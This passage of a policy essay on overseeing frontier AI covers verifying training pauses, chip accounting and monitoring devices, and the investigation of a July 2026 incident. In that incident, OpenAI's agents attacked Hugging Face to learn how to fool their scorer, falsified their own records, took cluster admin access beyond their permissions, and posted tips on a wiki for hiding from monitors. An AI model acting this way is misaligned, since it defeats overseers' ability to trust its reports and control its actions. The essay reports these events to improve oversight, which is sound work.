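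Neither OpenAI's August statement nor the press reports on the two pauses mention any outside check of the pause. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that year, but they were looking for weaknesses in it, and they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported. Somebody may have seen the training records privately. OpenAI had little obvious reason to invent a pause that delayed its work and cost it money, but under a mandatory slowdown, a developer that claimed to have stopped and secretly carried on would gain a lead over its competitors.

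### Evidence that training has stopped

An assessor checking the August pause would first need OpenAI to list the models it covered, the hour at which each run stopped and restarted, and the work that was allowed to continue. Then she could look for five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What she would expect to find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-use records | The chips from the paused runs are idle or doing permitted work | Training that someone has labelled as something else |
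| Job records | No job changes the weights of a listed model | Jobs that bypass the usual scheduling system |
| Saved copies of each model | The run restarts from the copy saved when it stopped | A second copy that someone trained elsewhere |
| Power draw | A fall, if the chips went idle | Training at a site where other work also changed |
| Staff interviews | Researchers give the same dates and exceptions | Work that few of them knew about |

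The saved copies are easy to check. On the first day of a pause, the developer gives the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. When training resumes, the assessor checks that it starts from a file with the same fingerprint.

Power draw is the easiest signal for an outsider to measure, but it would have been poor evidence of OpenAI's pause in September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this as "high-compute" testing with its strongest models, so some of the company's chips may have been as busy as before. Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise from outside, because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does. Even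 if all the permitted work stopped, a power meter accurate to 2 percent could miss 2,000 chips still training at a site with 100,000.

The company's internal records are much more informative, but the company writes them. The assessor should therefore compare sources that different people control. If a manager relabels a training job as testing, the job log will look fine, but the engineers who ran the job will know, and the log may not match the files it created. If the whole job is missing from the log, the assessor should find chips that drew power without any recorded work.

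OpenAI expects it will have to "hit pause" again. Two weeks is too short to negotiate access from scratch, so a government should agree the terms beforehand. The terms could require a developer to report each stop and restart within a day, file the fingerprints with the regulator, and let an assessor who already works on site see the logs. METR might be able to do some of this now, since its current work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If that is the run OpenAI held back in August, the records should show when it began.

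### Counting the chips in two countries

Checking a company is easier than checking a foreign state, which controls its own police, courts and electricity meters. *AI 2040* assumes that the United States and China will both cheat if they can. The deal it describes therefore has to work even if neither country trusts the other, and starts with chips.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Large-scale AI development needs big clusters of physical equipment, which are easier to detect. A government can keep chips away from people, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The government can also measure how much computing a set of chips can do.

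Tracking AI chips would resemble the way inspectors already track nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how nonproliferation treaties require states to declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors then check these declarations by taking measurements, verifying the layout of facilities and keeping the facilities under surveillance. However, an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has only answered customers' questions. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

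Astral Codex Ten describes how the United States and China would account for their AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories make them. Both governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to the factories to make sure they did. To find the chips already in use, the governments would start with the largest data centres, which are the size of small cities, and trace the rest through sales records. They would then move nearly all of the chips into declared data centres.

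A later essay on the same site, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the rules that would keep the accounts up to date. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them, and cruder switches would be used until that software is ready. The essay notes that the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities in January 2026, so some of the paperwork already exists.

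Satellite imagery can help verify part of the slowdown without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares companies' announcements with what was visible on the ground, including at a site in Memphis, and finds inconsistencies. It concludes that nobody should rely exclusively on official timelines, permits and company publications. A satellite image can show that a data centre exists and is growing, but not what its chips are computing. A project hidden underground or inside an ordinary factory would be much harder to spot.

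Ordinary phones and laptops are less of a worry for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. A government might manage to organise that, but it couldn't keep it secret.

### Inspectors who want to find cheating

Inspection teams at declared data centres in the United States and China would each include people sent by the other country. These inspectors would have a strong reason to catch the other side cheating, but the arrangement as a whole would be neutral because both countries take part. A Chinese inspector who missed a hidden training run in Texas would have failed her own government, so Beijing can believe her when she reports that she found nothing.

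Washington has reason to doubt a foreign inspector who reports a violation, since she might be exaggerating to win a concession. So both sides need to be able to examine the evidence behind any accusation. If she says that 2,000 chips are missing from a hall, an American official should be able to seal the hall and recount them with her the next morning. The two governments should also install and inspect the monitoring devices together, or each will claim that the other's devices are faulty.

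The two governments' opposed interests are a safeguard only on matters where they disagree. Plan A gives the example of American companies training a shared political bias into their models. The American government might like the bias, and the Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice it or might not care. The two governments could also agree to hide something from the rest of the world.

When a country slows down alone, no rival state sends inspectors to check on it. Competing developers could do some of that checking, within the limits on their role described earlier.

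### Devices that check what the chips are doing

Human inspectors can count chips but can't see what the chips are computing. The blogger nacicankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on the first version of a system that could monitor this. The data centre's operator declares what each group of chips is doing. The inspecting side checks these declarations with devices it adds to the building, outside the chips, and with a separate cluster of computers that can send out very little data.

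Inspectors can use such a system to check an operator's declarations by recomputation. The devices record the data travelling between the chips. Suppose the operator declares that a group of chips spent Tuesday answering customers with an approved model. The inspectors pick some of the recorded requests at random, run the same model on them in the separate cluster, and see whether the answers match the recorded ones. If 1 percent of the declarations were false and each check was reliable, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false declaration. The limit on outgoing data is meant to stop inspectors from copying the weights of a rival's model.

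Having the devices separate from the chips also helps. Most leading AI chips are American designs, and China would hardly trust a monitor that an American company had built into them, but both sides can take apart a simple external device to inspect it.

The technology for verifying a slowdown is not ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years, in a post whose author has recommended grants to groups working on it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot recomputation system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo, the hardware firm building the pilot, would benefit from more spending on verification. A second project described there may provide more useful evidence. In it, the startup Lucid Computing is testing such methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes both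 failures and successes.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants CAISI to help lead a consortium that would develop these tools and build a fully verifiable data centre. Even without a treaty, a government could use such a data centre to check its own developers. Until one is built, a slowdown would have to rely more on people, which is why Choussat and Khoja want to begin by giving human auditors comprehensive access.

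Monitoring also threatens privacy, because a device that records a data centre's traffic could let a government read what people write to their chatbots. The critic who asked whether Plan A is really a deal objects that the plan allows completely private use on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that costs about $40,000). Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private use. Allowing that larger share would be wise, because inspectors mainly need to know whether chips are training a model, and they can often find that out without reading anyone's conversations.

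### How long hidden chips would take

However good the inspections are, some chips will probably escape them. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's authors expect the two governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Suppose, then, that a country has declared 98.5 percent of its chips and hidden 1.5 percent. A training run that took 30 days on all the declared chips would take the hidden ones

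30 × 98.5 / 1.5 = 1,970 days,

or about 5.4 years. This assumes that both sets of chips are equally good and work equally well together.

Better algorithms shorten the wait. If new methods let the hidden project reach the same result with half the computing, it needs 2.7 years, and with a tenth of the computing it needs about six and a half months. The hidden share matters just as much:

| Share of chips hidden | Same algorithms | Half the computing | A tenth of the computing |
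|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16.3 years | 8.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.5% | 5.4 years | 2.7 years | 6.5 months |
| 2.5% | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 3.8 months |
| 5% | 1.6 years | 9 months | 2 months |

Algorithms may also improve while the hidden run is in progress. Suppose they become twice as efficient every year and the project can adopt each improvement immediately. After *T* years it has done as much useful work as (2^*T* − 1)/ln 2 years at the original efficiency. Setting this equal to 5.4 gives *T* ≈ 2.2 years.

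The 98.5 percent is the paper's estimate, and nobody has tested it by hiding chips from real inspectors. Small errors in the accounts would greatly change the number of chips found to be missing. If factory records show that a country received 10 million chips and inspectors find 9.85 million, 1.5 percent are missing. But if the factory records could be wrong by 1 percent either way, the true number missing could be from about 50,000 to 250,000. The corresponding waits in the table run from around 16 years down to around three, so a careful inspector would report the range.

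The calculation also compares the hidden project with a hypothetical single run using every declared chip in the country. If a typical developer trained its model for 30 days on a tenth of the declared chips, the hidden chips could repeat that run in about 200 days. That would be of limited concern, because under Plan A the developer's model is below the ceiling and anyone can already use it. The hidden project becomes a serious threat when it passes the ceiling, which requires experiments, failed runs and further training. Plan A estimates that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In that scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's total of around 200 million at the start of 2029.

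Some critics expect a small laboratory to find a fundamentally more efficient way for AI to learn. If AI could learn with a thousandth of the computing, counting chips would give almost no protection. Plan A deliberately slows algorithmic progress and relies on adding chips for most of the improvement in AI. That should reduce the danger, but inspectors can't verify that nobody has found a more efficient method. A hidden project can also learn more from the legal ones if their research is more open.

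### Four proposals for how open research should be

In a supplement to *AI 2040*, Plan A's authors compare four arrangements. They also make a rough guess at what fraction of the progress in algorithms would leak out under the first three:

| Proposal | Who sees the research | New training allowed? | Algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone; weights, some data and a few other secrets stay inside | Yes | 67% |
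| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site; others get reports that both governments have approved | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside | Yes | 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nobody needs to, because research that needs a lot of computing is illegal | No | No new ones to leak |

The plan recommends total research transparency. Companies would do their research in data centres separate from those that serve customers. The code, the experiments and the models' written reasoning would go into an on-site database, and whatever anyone requested from it would become public. Outsiders could buy computing time there and run experiments on the latest models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

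Model weights would stay in a second database that no person could view directly. To make them hard to steal, the site would be limited to sending out about one megabyte of data per second. At that rate, a 20-terabyte model would take about 230 days to copy. The limit alone would produce the "decades" of delay in the safety case that Alexander outlines only if the thief could use no more than about 3 percent of the connection. The rest of the design adds some protection by making users bid for the outgoing capacity and publishing a copy of everything that leaves.

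Under filtered transparency, algorithms leak mainly through researchers, who can remember how an algorithm works when they go home. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers on the site, but then officials and the public outside have to trust the auditors who are confined there too. A shutdown needs the least intrusive inspection, because inspectors check chips and buildings and never have to see anyone's algorithms.

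The leak estimates can be combined with the hidden-chip calculation. Suppose legal research makes training 16 times as efficient, which is four doublings, and the percentages give the share of those doublings that reaches a hidden project. Its 5.4-year run would shrink to about 10 months under total research transparency, 18 months under filtered transparency and 3.7 years under algorithmic security. (This ignores anything that the hidden project discovers for itself.)

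Openness looks reckless in these numbers, which assume that companies make the same amount of progress in all three cases. The authors expect openness to slow progress, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can read about the same day. If openness led to one doubling instead of four, the hidden run would take 3.4 years, nearly as long as under algorithmic security. The case for openness therefore depends heavily on how much openness and the rules together slow the search for better algorithms, and nobody has good evidence about that. The authors call the leak estimates very rough, say that they are not security experts, and invite security experts to make their own.

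### A few auditors or the whole public

The authors prefer openness mainly because they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects. If only officials and a few auditors can see the research, they will depend on the companies' own experts to explain it. Making the research public allows university researchers, competitors and critics to point out what the officials have missed.

They also think the public is harder to fool than a small team of auditors. A company disguising an illegal training run can learn which records the auditors usually check and keep those in order, but it can't predict what thousands of strangers will do with its logs. This is a good argument, especially now that many of those strangers could use AI agents to read the logs.

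But making something public doesn't ensure that anyone will examine it. During its September pause, OpenAI did security testing that found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, an open-source data compression tool that many companies use. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. Anyone could have read that code. A government that chose openness would still have to pay people to read the logs and make somebody responsible for dealing with the problems they find.

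Openness also has drawbacks that careful reading would not remove. Leading developers would lose trade secrets worth enormous sums, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China. The paper also mentions a subtler drawback. A company that must publish every experiment may avoid those that could make its models look dangerous, so assessors would have to run those experiments themselves or require the company to.

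However, relying on auditors leaves companies with an incentive to keep developing risky methods in private. One example is neuralese, in which a model reasons in a form people can't read. Under total research transparency, a company would gain little from neuralese, because competitors could copy the method at once and everyone could see the loss of safety. Under auditing, the method might remain the company's private advantage, so the company would have a reason to persuade the auditors that it is harmless.

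Cotra finds total research transparency very attractive. She thinks it would make compliance almost trivial to check, because outsiders could look for themselves and the rules wouldn't need to cover every case in advance. But she expects that the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited system of third-party auditing, because total transparency would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their most valuable secrets. Although her job at METR is to develop the auditing version, she says that anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether the AI systems are trustworthy.

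Her forecast looks right, at least for a slowdown that begins in one country. The large American developers have only recently begun to let a few assessors in, and OpenAI still limits which employees most assessors can talk to. As a middle option between auditing and full publication, a government could give security clearance to a few hundred researchers from universities, nonprofits and competing companies, and let them search the logs without telling the developer what they are looking for. This would make auditors harder to predict. It would leak less information than publication, but more than using a small team.

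### Officials who explain the evidence away

Algorism, the essay site cited earlier for its summary of Plan A's failure modes, accepts that the plan is unusually rigorous about things people can count, but objects that verification only produces evidence. Someone still has to decide whether a gap in the chip accounts is a clerical error or a sign of a secret project, and no device can verify that person's honesty. Algorism wants the officials who make these decisions to commit in advance to a published standard of conduct, which includes telling the truth when it is against their interests and repairing the harm they cause.

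The essay considers the objection that character doesn't matter because Plan A relies on incentives, above all the threat to destroy a cheating country's computing capacity. Algorism answers that such threats may deter deliberate cheating but do much less about self-deception. For example, a regulator who wants the slowdown to succeed may honestly believe that missing chips are a clerical error.

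Plan A gives a better reply in its case for openness. When the evidence is public, courts, legislators and outside experts can see whether a regulator is interpreting it reasonably. The regulator can still deceive herself, but other people can notice and say so. This reply is much weaker if the world ends up with auditing, because few people would see the evidence.

A government can also test part of an official's conduct by planting a false discrepancy in the chip accounts and seeing whether the inspector reports it, how long her superiors take to act and whether anyone softens the wording. It can remove some of the officials' discretion beforehand, for example by requiring a recount within seven days of finding any unexplained gap above 0.5 percent. A public promise of honesty adds little to these measures, since the officials most likely to explain away a warning will sincerely believe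 they are being honest. Algorism is still right that no test can show how a president will behave in a real crisis.

### Whether openness amounts to a deal

One critic doubts that Plan A is a deal, because most agreements narrow what the parties can fight over and set out how to settle the rest, which this plan doesn't do. Kokotajlo replied that openness and a mutual threat to destroy computing capacity would already improve on the present, when neither country can see inside the other's companies.

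The critic then compared this threat with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other can detect them. The signal for dangerous AI would be a judgment by experts, who often disagree, that something was probably unsafe. A leader might ignore such a signal, or use it as an excuse to destroy a competitor's data centres for economic reasons. Knowing this, a government might refuse to sign.

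This is a strong objection to relying on the threat of destruction, but it applies to some of the things inspectors check more than others. Some breaches are nearly as clear as a missile on a radar screen, such as a hall of undeclared chips, a monitoring device that someone has cut open, or a training run missing from the register. Before signing, the two governments could agree on a fixed response to each of these, such as a recount or a temporary halt at that site, with destruction as a last resort. They could also have a joint technical panel confirm the facts. Neither step would help with a dispute like the one over continual learning, where both sides already agree on the facts.

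## Investigating a serious incident

A scheduled audit tests for dangers the assessor thought of in advance, but an incident can expose one that nobody foresaw. It also shows how a model, its monitors and the company's staff interact in day-to-day operation. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the program they thought would score their work.

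The attack also showed how slowly OpenAI noticed its own agents' role. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on July 20. Planted misbehaviour can test a company's monitors, but it wouldn't have shown how long OpenAI would take to suspect its own agents.

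Investigations are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because one attack doesn't establish a failure rate and nobody can investigate an incident that went unnoticed. A government therefore still needs the scheduled audits.

An investigator should preserve the records first, then settle the scope, get the full data, interview staff, try to reproduce the behaviour, and publish. The most detailed public example is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the July attack.

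### The terms at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and worked in its offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but used about $400,000 in free model credits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for anything else they wanted.

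OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and the agreement limited them to seven questions. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.

### Preserving records that the agents can change

Unlike the wreckage of a plane, AI agents may still be running after an incident and may be able to alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

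The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, and Platformer reports that agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between July 13 and 19. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

Other evidence disappeared during routine repairs. On July 6, while fixing an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the system on which agents had been leaving one another messages. This erased the messages, which would have been important evidence two weeks later. A government should require developers to keep agents' logs where no agent can edit them. It should also require developers to copy any system that agents have misused before wiping it, even if the misuse looks minor. The copies should include the weights of the models involved, so that an investigator can run the models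 later.

### Deciding what counts as the incident

The period OpenAI chose ran from June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the records the investigators saw were from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This period is sensible for studying the attack but poor for finding out how OpenAI lost control of its agents, because it leaves out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and most of the time during which agents took over the research cluster.

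The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The investigators could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

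Evidence of a wider pattern became public within two weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found OpenAI's agents had used a little-used programming site as a message board for about two months. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Wijk and colleagues had heard from several OpenAI researchers that the models tended to set up unauthorised message boards, but could not pursue this within the agreed scope.

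A government's investigator should therefore set the scope of the investigation herself. She can start from the harm and work backwards to its causes and forwards to anything the same agents did next. If the developer thinks the scope is too broad, it can appeal to the referee who settles disputes over access, and she keeps working during the appeal.

### What the second and third visits added

The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the findings changed each time.

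| Visit | Main records | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | A partial account, with serious doubts about what was missing |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts | Approximate times for events; which agents wrote some of the messages; that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
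| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had | How the agents organised their largest projects; that some agents had falsified their records |

The team found the gap with a check that other investigators could copy. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the activity. With the larger set of transcripts, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely author.

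If one message in a sample of 100 can't be traced to these agents, the true share that can be traced could be as low as about 95 percent, which is still very good coverage. The check works because the messages and the transcripts are separate records. If a company held back the transcripts of its worst agents, their messages would match none of the transcripts it provided. The check would fail only if the company removed those messages too.

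A report based on the first visit alone would have covered a minority of the activity and missed the falsified records. OpenAI deserves credit for letting the team return. But when the team asked for broader data on August 3, OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time, and chose to continue with the existing data. It supplied the larger set after its own check confirmed the gap. An investigator with legal powers could have insisted on the broader data when the team first asked for it.

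### Using AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, the whole set was almost four billion tokens, which would take one person about a hundred years to read full-time. The team had to give most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

These agents made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. The team ran 12 searches over the final set of transcripts but had little time to read and use the results of three of them.

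Bias was harder to correct. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one agent had used stolen credentials and disguised what it was doing, a reviewing agent suggested this was less worrying than it looked because the other agents on the message board had approved. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear case of a reviewing agent lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

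The number of agents on the board came mostly from simple searches and is probably about right. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends much more on the reviewing model's judgement, so I consider it tentative.

Three people could not have understood the attack in six days without AI, so *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) is too harsh in describing the investigation as a real-world test of using AI against rogue AI in which AI came up short. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, is taking a more useful approach by developing approval processes to ensure that AI tools don't compromise the technical accuracy of its work.

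An AI investigator could similarly have models from two developers search the same transcripts. Suppose one finds 60 cases of tampering, the other finds 50, and 40 cases are on both lists. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the total is about 60 × 50 / 40, or 75. Together they have found 70, so about five are still missing. If both models overlook the same kinds of cases, this estimate will be too low, so people should still read a random sample of the transcripts.

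### Interviews and reproduction

The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about how they had assembled the data and how they interpreted the agents' behaviour, and found them forthcoming. But the interviews stayed within the agreed subjects, and the German site episode suggests that staff might have known about other relevant matters. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. An investigator should interview people separately, without a manager present, and ask each what similar incidents they have seen.

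The team couldn't reproduce the behaviour because about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which the team couldn't run. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is a reasonable precaution, but it meant the team couldn't test their explanations.

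Their best explanation of why the agents cheated is that many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, along with enough computing power to keep trying for days. OpenAI's own report supports this with its finding that 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent. But hard tasks may simply give agents more to discuss. To find out whether impossible tasks cause the cheating, someone would have to give the same model possible and impossible tasks in a sealed environment and compare what it does.

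### Publishing, and the dispute over independence

The investigators sent OpenAI several drafts. OpenAI requested redactions and commented on the structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which the investigators had not seen beforehand.

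Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, objected that METR depends on companies' goodwill. He wanted dozens of people with no relationship to the company to investigate for as long as they needed.

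Members of Congress also objected. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused the investigators anything. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for its logs, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released them and had pointed to the METR and Redwood report, among other things. A company can thus use a narrow investigation as a reason not to allow a wider one.

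METR had anticipated much of this in the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this concern had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their claims and conclusions on the questions in scope, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

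The critics are right about the scope, and METR's reply doesn't address that point. Wildeford's comparison fits the period before July 7 much better than the attack itself, for which the team recovered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The findings don't look softened to please OpenAI, though readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter. METR's worry about deterring companies is reasonable as long as they can refuse access, but it would mostly disappear if they had to grant it.

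### Comparison with an accident investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body for AI incidents modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the July attack. The two arrangements differ at nearly every step:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
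|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The company, by invitation | The agency, under its legal powers |
| Preserving evidence | The company decides what to keep | Operators must preserve wreckage and records |
| Obtaining evidence | Requests that the company may refuse | Subpoenas |
| Staff and experts | Nine researchers; a team of three | May question employees and hire outside experts |
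| The report | The company may remove non-public information | The agency decides what to conclude and publishes it |

Arnold and Llerena would also protect developers. Investigations would open only after clear triggers and cover only matters related to the incident, the law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that several didn't investigate the same event. These limits are fair as long as the agency decides what the incident includes. Otherwise a developer could argue that the takeover of its research cluster was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

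AI incidents are easier to hide than plane crashes, because agents can misbehave inside a company for months without any outsider knowing. An AI investigator therefore needs developers to report incidents, including those that happen in training and harm nobody. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered these events. The EU requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German site, but would not say when.

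### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Investigators of an AI incident have one great advantage over the NTSB, because they can rerun the incident as often as they like. In late July, just before it began work at OpenAI, METR published a proposal that makes use of this, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

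Investigators would establish what happened, much as the team did at OpenAI, and examine whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. They would also look into the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly. Finally, they would assess whether the company's planned fixes would reliably deal with it.

After a serious incident, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or the environments the agents worked in, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

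An ablation test for the July attack might work as follows, with invented numbers. The investigator takes a copy of the model saved before the suspect training and trains two versions from it, one with impossible tasks and one without. She then gives each version 200 new impossible tasks. If the first cheats on 120 of them and the second on 30, the training explains much of the behaviour, and removing those tasks would be a useful fix. If both cheat on about 120, the company needs a different fix.

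Retraining a frontier model could cost far more than the $400,000 of credits used at OpenAI, and under a slowdown it would need the regulator's approval. The investigator could save money by using a smaller model or a shorter run, but the smaller model might not behave the same way.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. A government could require a first report within 30 days and a root-cause report later, and make the company preserve its models and data until the second is finished. It couldn't investigate every incident this way, since METR's Frontier Risk Report alone listed 44. It might reserve full investigations for cases where agents broke into another organization's systems, tampered with their own records or kept going after someone had tried to stop them. The July attack would have met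 the first two criteria. The German site would probably have met the third, because one agent responded to the moderators' deletions by directing the others to a backup page.

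## Turning findings into government decisions

Suppose that ten days before a model's planned release, an assessor discovers that a simple trick gets past its filters, and that without the filters the model can take over a well-defended network. Someone has to decide who hears about it, how much the public learns and whether the release goes ahead. A government will make these decisions better if it sets the rules before anyone knows which company they will hurt.

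### Who receives the finding

The developer needs to hear the findings quickly because only it can repair the filters, but the government should hear them too. California's new law on AI auditors requires an auditor to give her report to the company she audited, but not to the state (enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A state report of November 2026 recommends a better arrangement for frontier developers, in which auditors give regulators their unredacted findings (summarised in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

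The law should also name the official who receives the finding and set a deadline for a written reply, perhaps five working days. Otherwise each agency can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

Someone other than the developer should publish the conclusion. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the outside evaluator publish its own review of the developer's risk report. The review would cover whether the report contained enough information, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with its overall risk assessment. In the example, the assessor could publish immediately that the filters had failed, but wait to describe the trick until the developer had fixed the problem.

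A government can also stop its own assessor from publishing. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June. The administration then ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its model Fable, the first time it had given an AI company such an order. If CAISI's tests played any part in that decision, outsiders couldn't check them. A legal duty to publish at least a short conclusion would make it harder for officials to order an assessor to stop publishing.

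### OpenAI's blueprint

A finding can have consequences of four strengths:

- *Advice*: the assessor recommends changes and the developer decides what to do.
- *Disclosure*: the developer still decides, but the public sees the finding and the developer's answer.
- *Review*: the finding starts a deeper examination, or obliges an official to make a decision by a set date.
- *A stop*: the developer has to halt training, internal use or release.

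OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

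The blueprint would still improve on the voluntary testing of 2026. Developers couldn't refuse the evaluation, and a company that ignored a serious warning would have to do so publicly. Organizations certified by CAISI would also regularly assess internal deployment, security and monitoring, and report their findings to CAISI.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique named after the blueprint, focuses on the missing power to stop a release. Fatima Faisal Khan, who works at the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, writes that without this power "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory", because only reputation and the prospect of being sued for severe harm restrain a developer. She thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, since a lawsuit can't undo one.

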